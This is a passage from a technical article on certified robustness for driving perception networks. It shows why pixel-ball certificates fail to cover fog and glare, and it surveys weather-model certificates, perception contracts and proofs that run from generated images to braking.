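| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet, an older network with a limited slope | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 39.8% | 30.7% |
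| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt with generated training data (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Smoothing can do better at large ℓ2 radii, at the cost of a probabilistic guarantee and many runs per picture.

Progress in certified accuracy has been uneven. LipNeXt raised it on ImageNet at radius 1 by 8 percentage points over earlier networks with a limited slope. At the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, plain interval training reaches 35.3% certified accuracy, and years of refinement have added about half a point. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves this radius out of its comparison of such methods because networks with a limited slope have long performed better there.

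Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the pictures they use for the final test. When the team tuned on separate pictures instead, CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse. The team tuned on the test pictures for its own main results, so the Tiny ImageNet figure in the table is probably somewhat too high as well.

The loss of ordinary accuracy would matter a great deal in a car. At 8/255, AD-CERT's network mislabels 46% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, while the uncertified network it learned from mislabels 26%. None of the pictures come from driving datasets, and interpreting a street scene with dozens of small objects is harder than naming one object in a photograph.

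Many current driving networks also use attention, which lets each part of the input influence how the network processes the others. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks. Smoothing still works for attention-based networks because it doesn't depend on how a network is built.

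### How far outside the ball fog lies

The following comparison with fog and glare is the author's calculation, not a published result. It uses the fog model I = J·t + A(1 − t) introduced earlier and treats brightness directly as pixel value.

Take a dark car 50 metres away with a brightness J of 0.2, in fog with a brightness A of 0.9 and a visibility range of 100 metres. At the 2% contrast threshold, β is 3.912/100, or about 0.039 per metre, so

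t = exp(−0.039 × 50) ≈ 0.14

The pixel's value rises from 0.2 to about 0.80. This change of 0.60 is about 19 times 8/255, the largest ℓ∞ radius in the table.

The ball covers the pixel only if (A − J)(1 − t) is at most 8/255. With A − J = 0.7, t must be at least 0.955, which requires visibility of about 4.3 kilometres, far above the 1-kilometre upper limit for fog.

| Visibility range | Change to the pixel at 50 m | Multiple of 8/255 |
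|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.60 | 19 |
| 300 m | 0.34 | 11 |
| 1 km (the limit for fog) | 0.12 | 4 |
| 4.3 km | 0.03 | 1 |

With the 5% threshold, the first multiple would be 17 instead of 19, and the ball would cover the pixel at visibilities of about 3.3 kilometres or more.

Bright objects change less, because their brightness is already close to that of the fog. But an ℓ∞ ball contains a picture only if every pixel value has changed by no more than the limit, so dark objects can still put the foggy picture outside it. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a surface as dark as this car stays within the limit only if it is less than 1.2 metres from the camera.

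Adjusting the camera's exposure keeps the full change from reaching the network but cannot undo the loss of contrast. Suppose the road beside the car is equally far away and has a brightness of 0.4. Fog raises the car's pixels by 0.60 and the road's by 0.43. If the camera subtracted the best possible constant from both, each would still be off by 0.086, nearly three times the radius. Stretching the contrast as well could restore both values, but the right amount depends on distance, and stretching also amplifies the noise.

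### Glare

When the sun saturates the part of the image that shows the dark car, the car's pixels go from 0.2 to 1. This change of 0.8 is about 25 times 8/255. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 covers a saturated pixel only if the pixel's value was at least 247 out of 255, or almost white, before the glare.

The ℓ2 norm allows large changes in a few places, but even the largest radius in the table is too small to cover a change of 0.8 in all three colour values of one pixel, which gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.39. The same change across a 20 by 20 pixel patch of glare gives a distance of about 28.

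### Why a larger ε is not the answer

A certificate covering the fog example would need an ℓ∞ radius of 0.6, and no useful network can have one that large. Every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so a ball of radius 0.5 around any picture contains the same plain grey picture. If a network had such certificates for a picture of a truck and a picture of an empty road, it would have to label the grey picture both "truck" and "empty road". At that radius, only a network that gives every picture the same label can have certificates everywhere.

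A certificate against small pixel changes covers a ball of pictures around the original, in which every pixel can change independently. Fog changes a picture in a specific way that depends mainly on the density of the fog and the distance to each object. A ball large enough to include one foggy picture therefore also includes an enormous number of pictures that no weather could produce. Certificates built around a model of the weather avoid this problem, but they depend on how accurate the model is.

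Even an unlimited radius would leave other problems. The first is that a certificate guarantees only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong about a picture, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong within the radius. This is because the formulas for the radius use the network's own scores or votes, not the true label. Certified accuracy hides this problem because researchers measure it on pictures whose true label they know, and count only those the network gets right. On the road, nobody supplies the true label. In Tempe, each of the wrong labels that Uber's software gave the pedestrian could in principle have had a valid certificate.

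In fog, a certificate can guarantee that a network misses an obstacle. In the fog with 100 metres of visibility, an unlit truck with a brightness of 0.2 differs from the fog behind it by 0.7·t. Beyond 79 metres, the difference is below 8/255. A network certified to that radius on the image of the empty, foggy road must therefore also report an empty road when a truck is that far away.

The car in the earlier stopping example needs 105 metres to stop, so it would hit the truck unless it could steer around it. With a radius of 2/255, the truck becomes distinguishable at 115 metres, which would be just far enough away. A larger certified radius makes the car worse at detecting objects in fog, because the network has to ignore faint differences, and a truck in fog may differ only faintly from its background.

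A certificate is of little use when an unfamiliar object fits none of the network's labels. For example, it may guarantee only that the network will keep labeling a sofa on the road a "car". Some certified networks have an extra output for abstaining, used when the gap between the top two scores is too small for the required radius. This output indicates whether the answer is stable, but it doesn't reliably detect unfamiliar objects, because the gap can be large for them too.

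A certificate also applies to only one frame, and the next frame usually differs by more than the certificate covers. Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures a second from a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped car 20 metres ahead. With a typical lens, the stopped car is about 90 pixels wide in one frame and 93 in the next, so each edge moves by one or two pixels. Where the car's dark edge, with a brightness of 0.2, covers road with a brightness of 0.5, a pixel changes by 0.3, almost ten times the certified limit of 8/255.

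The system can calculate a new certificate for every frame, which is easy when the Lipschitz constant is known. But certificates for two successive frames don't guarantee that the labels agree, or that the tracking software keeps the object's history if the labels differ.

No certificate can restore information that the camera did not record. If glare saturates the part of the image where a truck would appear, the picture is the same with or without the truck. Any network then gives the same output for both scenes and is wrong about one of them.

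### What small balls are good for

The research is still useful because an attacker looks for the worst possible change, which random tests are very unlikely to find. Brau and colleagues note that such changes are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance, and that researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that later failed against better attacks. Only a proof can rule out attacks within the radius that nobody has thought of yet. Small pixel changes can make a detector's boxes move or disappear, so someone who can tamper with a car's camera data could use them to hide a pedestrian.

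Small balls are also a sensible place to start, because they are simple to define without a model of weather or traffic, and researchers can compare their results directly. They can apply the tools they developed for small balls, such as interval bounds, to other sets of inputs.

Some harmless disturbances do fall inside the ball. Rounding a value to 8 bits changes it by at most half a step, well within even the smallest radius in the table. Random sensor noise may fall outside it. If the noise in a 1,920 by 1,080 colour picture has a standard deviation of two steps, roughly 400 of its 6.2 million values will be off by more than eight steps. This puts the picture outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, even though a person would see only a faint grain.

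### Does robust training help in bad weather?

A network trained to resist small changes might cope better with large natural ones, even if no certificate covers them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that networks are vulnerable to attacks for the same underlying reason that they make errors on noisy pictures, so progress on one problem should help with the other. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that adversarial training (training on attacked pictures) and training with random noise both made networks more robust to every type of noise tested and to many types of blur. That could be useful in a car, whose camera pictures are noisy at night and blurred by movement.

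For fog and low contrast, both papers found the opposite. The table shows how accurately two networks labelled CIFAR-10 pictures with these corruptions.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, mildest | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Fog, middle severity | 94.0% | 79.2% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% |
| Low contrast, mildest | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| Low contrast, middle severity | 93.7% | 82.1% |
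| Low contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% |

Part of the difference probably comes from lower accuracy overall, since the adversarially trained network is already 8 points less accurate in the mildest fog. But the gap grows to 32 points in the densest fog, so this network is also more sensitive to fog. Training with random noise also lowered accuracy on fog and low contrast.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* attributes the pattern to the scale of the changes. Noise alters fine detail from one pixel to the next, while fog and low contrast mainly alter broad areas of light and dark. Both kinds of robust training teach a network to rely less on fine detail and more on broad areas, which makes it more vulnerable to fog and low contrast. The truck calculation suggests a second possible reason, which is that a network that has learned to ignore small differences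 in brightness will do badly when fog makes all the differences small.

These experiments tested robust training, not certificates, and used small images with simulated fog. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the fog in such benchmarks is a poor guide to real fog, so the loss on a real road could be quite different in size. The network in the Passat that drove through glare and rain after retraining had trained on simulated bad conditions, not on small adversarial changes, so it isn't a counterexample. A manufacturer that makes a network robust to attacks therefore needs to retest it in fog, even if the earlier version passed.

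## Certificates for weather models and for whole drives

Some researchers replace the pixel ball with a set of images in which pixels may change a great deal, but only as haze or different sunlight would change them, and certify networks over that set. Others try to prove that a whole manoeuvre is safe. Both groups have produced proofs, mostly for tiny images and simulated roads.

### Haze as a single number

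Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, replaced the ball with a formula for haze:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here x is a pixel of the clear picture, C is the colour of the haze, and ε is the haze's density, from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing but haze). For a flat object at distance d, this is the fog model used earlier, with ε = 1 − exp(−βd). As ε rises, the picture moves along a straight line towards one filled with the colour C, so the verifier has to check only that line.

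The check uses Marabou, a program that decides whether a set of constraints on a network has a solution. The constraints require that every pixel follow the haze formula, that ε be at most some limit p, and that a wrong label score at least as high as the right one. If no solution exists, the network labels the picture correctly at every haze density up to p.

Paterson and colleagues ran this check on two small networks that read German speed-limit signs in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, using 30 pictures of one type of sign. On one picture, the second network had a larger ℓ∞ radius than the first (0.006 against 0.002) but withstood less haze (up to 0.53 against 0.62). If the sign were 50 metres away, those haze limits would correspond to visibility of about 260 metres for the second network and 200 metres for the first. A pixel certificate is evidently a poor guide to which network copes better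 with fog.

For all 30 pictures, the formal check gave the same limit as a quick search with test pictures, so it found no failure that testing had missed. This is unsurprising when only one parameter varies. A proof is more useful when several parameters vary together, because the number of test pictures needed to cover every combination grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Robustness to haze can also be meaningless. In tests of two larger networks, haze had almost no effect on the classification of one class of sign, because both networks gave that label to a plain, haze-coloured picture. A certificate for such a sign could extend to ε = 1, where haze completely hides the sign.

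### A fog proof, step by step

In a street scene, distances vary, so thickening fog moves the picture along a curve instead of a straight line. Take an invented picture with two pixels. One shows a truck 50 metres away with a brightness of 0.2, and the other a building 100 metres away with a brightness of 0.5. The fog's own brightness is 0.9. If u = exp(−50β) is the share of light that survives 50 metres, then

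truck pixel = 0.9 − 0.7u
building pixel = 0.9 − 0.4u²

Suppose the network's score is the building pixel minus the truck pixel minus 0.2, and the network reports the truck if the score is above zero. The aim is to certify the network for every fog with a visibility of at least 300 metres, which means β from 0 to 0.013 at the 2% threshold.

Over that range, the truck pixel lies between 0.20 and 0.54 and the building pixel between 0.50 and 0.79. Interval bounds give a lowest score of about −0.24, so the proof fails. These bounds combine a truck in thick fog with a building in clear air, which cannot happen if the fog is uniform. The verifier can exclude most such combinations by splitting the range of β into five equal parts and bounding the score in each.

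| Visibility | Lowest score from the ranges | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range at once | −0.235 | 0.056 |
| Over 1,500 m | 0.014 | 0.100 |
| 750 to 1,500 m | 0.031 | 0.102 |
| 500 to 750 m | 0.036 | 0.090 |
| 375 to 500 m | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| 300 to 375 m | 0.024 | 0.056 |

The lowest score in each of the five parts is above zero, which proves that the network detects the truck throughout the range. The densest of these fogs lies far outside the pixel balls discussed earlier. The network misses the truck when visibility is below about 190 metres, so splitting the range further could not produce a proof there.

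The proof covers only fog that follows the formula. Suppose spray from the truck reduces visibility in front of it to the equivalent of 230 metres, while visibility along the line of sight to the building stays at 300. The score falls to about −0.01 and the network misses the truck, although the general visibility is within the certified range. A proof could allow for small departures from the formula by adding a pixel ball around every point of the curve. Here, even with perfectly tight bounds, that ball could have a radius of only 0.028, or about seven steps of an 8-bit image.

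### Sets learned from examples

Many conditions have no convenient formula. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a generator on pairs of pictures that show the same scene with and without a disturbance. The generator g takes a clean picture x and a short list of numbers z, called the latent vector, and produces a disturbed version. The set to certify is every picture g(z, x) for which the norm of z is at most ε. Because the allowed values of z form a ball, existing methods such as randomized smoothing apply directly.

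To check whether the set contains the real disturbances, Wong and Kolter take a disturbed picture, search for the closest picture the generator can make within the limit on z, and record the distance. The average distance was 0.005 for 12 kinds of severe blur, weather and digital corruption on CIFAR-10, and 0.006 for photographs of real rooms and objects under changing light.

If those numbers are mean squared errors, the example of a distance that Wong and Kolter give, an error of 0.005 means that pixel values are typically off by about 0.07, or 18 steps out of 255. The closest picture in the set may therefore differ from the real one by more than most pixel certificates cover. The largest of Wong and Kolter's three main values of ε for the corruptions corresponds to the 75th percentile of the encoded pictures, so a quarter of them fall outside it.

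At that largest limit, a network trained on the worst pictures in the learned set labelled 56% of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 18% for a network trained directly on the corrupted pictures. These accuracies were measured against particular attacks and are not certified, and the weather was simulated.

A learned model can also produce weather that is too mild. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports on traffic-sign classifiers trained with a learned model of snow. They lost 20 to 25% of their accuracy between the second and fifth levels of snow, while ordinary classifiers lost nearly 40%. The training helped, but a guarantee over the learned snow would not have held in the heaviest snow.

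### Cameras and lidar together

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents the first certificates for detectors that combine a camera with lidar. The certificates cover a car ahead that turns or moves closer or farther away, but they don't cover weather. The method renders the car at closely spaced angles, adds random noise to the image and the lidar points, and takes the median output, as in the detector smoothing described earlier.

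The noise has to bridge the gaps between the angles. If no version of the scene differs from the nearest rendered one by more than M_x in the picture and M_p in the points, and the noise has standard deviations σ_x and σ_p, the guaranteed confidence is the detector's score at the percentile

Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²))

If both ratios are 1, this is the 8th percentile. The detector then has to give the car a confidence of at least 0.8 in about 92% of the noisy copies at every angle. Covering 60 degrees in steps of 0.1 degrees, with 1,000 copies at each step, takes 600,000 runs per scene.

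The table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes that Huang and colleagues could certify with 95% confidence, using images of 64 by 87 pixels. "Located" means the predicted and true boxes overlap in at least half of the volume they cover together.

| Detector | Sensors | Detected, turned up to 30° | Located, turned up to 30° | Detected, 10 to 15 m away | Located, 10 to 15 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
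| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All four detectors found and located the car in every unaltered scene. Results for the two detectors that combine sensors differ so much that the way of combining them clearly matters more than having a second sensor. SECOND's zeros for detection reflect low confidence scores more than a failure to find the car, since its location of the car was certifiable in every scene for turns of up to 20 degrees.

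The same method could in principle certify a model against fog, because it needs only a disturbance with measurable parameters. This would first require a simulation in which a single fog parameter, β, determines both the camera image and the lidar points. The guarantee also assumes that the scene changes smoothly enough between neighbouring angles, which has been checked only by experiment.

### Small errors, late braking

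Even a perfect certificate for every picture would not prove that the whole drive is safe. The car in the earlier example travels at 30 metres per second and needs 75 metres to stop. Its controller brakes fully, without delay, as soon as the estimated distance to a stopped truck falls to 80 metres, which leaves a margin of 5 metres. Suppose a certificate guarantees that the estimate is never more than 10% off.

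| Error in the estimated distance | True distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 5% too far | 76.2 m | Stops 1.2 m short |
| 10% too far | 72.7 m | Hits the truck at 12 mph |
| 20% too far | 66.7 m | Hits the truck at 22 mph |

In the third row, the car crashes even though every frame satisfies its certificate. Fog can push the errors in all the frames in the same direction, so averaging over many frames may not reduce them as it would random errors.

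Errors can also grow when software combines frames. If a system calculates a vehicle's relative speed from two distances measured 0.1 seconds apart, and each distance may be wrong by half a metre, the speed may be wrong by 10 metres per second. A stopped truck could then appear to be moving at 22 mph.

If the controller in this example brakes at an estimated 82.5 metres, a 10% error still leaves the 75 metres it needs. A guarantee for the drive therefore requires a bound on the perception error and a controller designed to tolerate it.

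### Perception contracts

A perception contract formalises this division of labour. As Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it, the contract M assigns to each true state x of the car and its surroundings a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It has to satisfy two conditions over a set R of safe states:

- **Conformance:** in every state in R and every environment covered, the perception system's estimate lies in M(x).
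- **Correctness:** whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, its action keeps the car in R.

For the braking car, R contains the states from which it can still stop, and M(x) runs from 0.9 to 1.1 times the true distance. Correctness follows from the arithmetic above. Conformance is harder to show because no equation describes what a large network does with every possible camera image.

Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues developed the approach for a car that keeps its lane, in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021). The perception system included LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in 512-by-256-pixel images, and estimated the car's distance from the lane's centre and its angle to the lane. The contract bounded the errors in both estimates separately for different parts of the state space. Program analysis then proved that the controller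 would keep the car in its lane if the perception system met the contract, but the researchers could only test on data whether it did. This allows a proof about driving to include a full-sized network without verifying the network itself.

When fog pushes the error outside the bound, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. With the safer trigger of 82.5 metres and an error of 20%, the braking car hits the truck at 19 mph. If the detector misses the truck altogether, it produces no distance estimate to bound.

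One response is to work out in advance which conditions break the contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) does this for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates. The method narrows the states and environments until the contract holds, and it identified a low sun as a condition that might make the system unsafe. Applied to a car, the method would produce an operational design domain with a reason for each limit.

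### Proofs that run from pixels to brakes

A more ambitious approach includes the camera in the proof by replacing it with a neural network that generates images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues trained such a network to draw the view from an aircraft's wing for any position and heading on a runway. They joined it to the steering network, so that the combined network took in the aircraft's state and two latent variables instead of 128 pixels. They divided the states into 16,384 cells and proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway from any position on it if it started with a reasonably small heading error. If it started within 10 degrees of straight, it would be near the centre line within 16 seconds.

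The proof holds only for pictures that the generator can produce. To find out how many it misses, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training picture to the closest generated one. This exposed a faulty generator that left out the centre-line dashes. But the comparison used 8-by-16-pixel pictures of a single 200-metre stretch of runway from one flight simulator, and they left other weather for later work.

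Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied the method to emergency braking. Their generator has about 29,000 parameters and produces 32-by-32-pixel colour images given the distance to an obstacle and the height of the sun, which ranges from the horizon to overhead. A network with 98,000 parameters estimates the distance from the image, and a second network chooses how hard to brake, 20 times a second. The starting states cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, and are divided into 10,000 cells.

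After 550 hours on a high-end graphics processor, the procedure had proved 4,677 cells safe and found a collision in 3,498. The other 1,825 were still undecided, nearly all because the procedure had not yet analysed them.

The total overstates how much the proofs show about perception, because in many cells the camera makes no difference. In this model the car slows by 2.53 metres per second squared even without braking, and by 7.93 with full braking. At speed v it always stops within about v²/5.06 metres, whatever the networks do, and it can never stop in less than v²/15.86. By these limits, about 3,800 cells are safe even without the camera, and about 3,300 contain states in which a crash is unavoidable. The outcome depends on perception in the remaining 2,900 or so. If the proofs cover all the cells that are safe without the camera, they also cover about 900 of those 2,900.

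Akinwande and colleagues got better results on an older greyscale version of the test. They reached a verdict on every cell and proved 6,536 safe, which covers nearly all the cells where the camera matters. But that version used an earlier team's generator, whose pictures look much less like the simulator's. They scored 0.45 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.82 for the new colour generator.

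Even the better generator has a root-mean-square error of about 0.12 per pixel value, nearly four times 8/255. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links the generator to the camera it replaces. The sun's height is the generator's only variable, so the proof doesn't cover fog or rain. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes the underlying problem as unsolved, because no established method can mathematically model the range of images a real system might encounter.

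A more accurate network can also make safety harder to prove. A larger network based on attention estimated distances with less than half the error of the smaller one, but in 10 hours of computing the procedure proved only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the smaller network.

### Checking the assumption on the road

All these guarantees depend on an assumption about the weather, so a car needs to detect when that assumption no longer holds. It cannot test a perception contract directly, because it would need to know the true distance to check whether its estimate is within 10% of it.

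Miao and colleagues invert the contract, as *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had done. For each estimate, a second network predicts the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. The car provably stays safe if the set always contains the true state and an action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

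Miao and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that kept its lane and followed another vehicle, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With real detection networks, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 runs in fog and rain, though the researchers had chosen the five weather settings because perception failed in them. The correction made 33 of those 45 runs safe and lengthened the journeys by only 2.8% on average.

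In the other 12, the predicted set left out the true state at some point. On separate test data, it contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 estimates would be 84%. But an error does not necessarily cause a crash. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, and another controller completed every run on the same roads in the same weather.

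When the detector reports "no vehicle" in thick fog, the method's predicted set should still include a truck just beyond its range in the fog, and the car would then drive slowly enough to stop within that range. But the set will include the truck only if the software has information that there is fog.

Other monitors look for unusual inputs and come with a statistical guarantee. In one common form, conformal prediction, engineers compute a strangeness score for 999 pictures from ordinary driving and set the alarm threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new picture from the same conditions then has at most a 1% chance of setting off the alarm. At ten pictures a second, that could still mean six false alarms a minute. More importantly, the guarantee limits false alarms in familiar weather but doesn't limit missed alarms in fog, because foggy pictures come from different conditions and a smooth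 grey road may get a low score.

This is a mathematical version of the difficulty that Tesla's degradation detection faces. The monitor depends on the same camera as the detector, and a certificate for the monitor would need its own assumption about the weather.

Contracts also make the earlier cross-check between camera and radar precise. If the camera measures a truck at 90 metres and its contract allows an error of 10% of the true distance, the truck is between 82 and 100 metres away. If a radar accurate to 2 metres measures it at 70 metres, the truck is between 68 and 72 metres away. The two ranges do not overlap, so at least one contract is broken, and the car can slow down without knowing which one. This comparison works only if both sensors detect the truck.

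An instrument that measures visibility directly would not need to recognise anything. The car could slow down whenever the reading fell below the certified range, such as the 300 metres in the fog example. Paterson and colleagues suggest using such a sensor to switch between networks, because one of theirs was the most accurate in clear air and another was the most accurate once the haze density passed about 0.7. However, such a sensor measures only the air around the car, so it would miss a bank of fog or a cloud of dust that begins 100 metres ahead.
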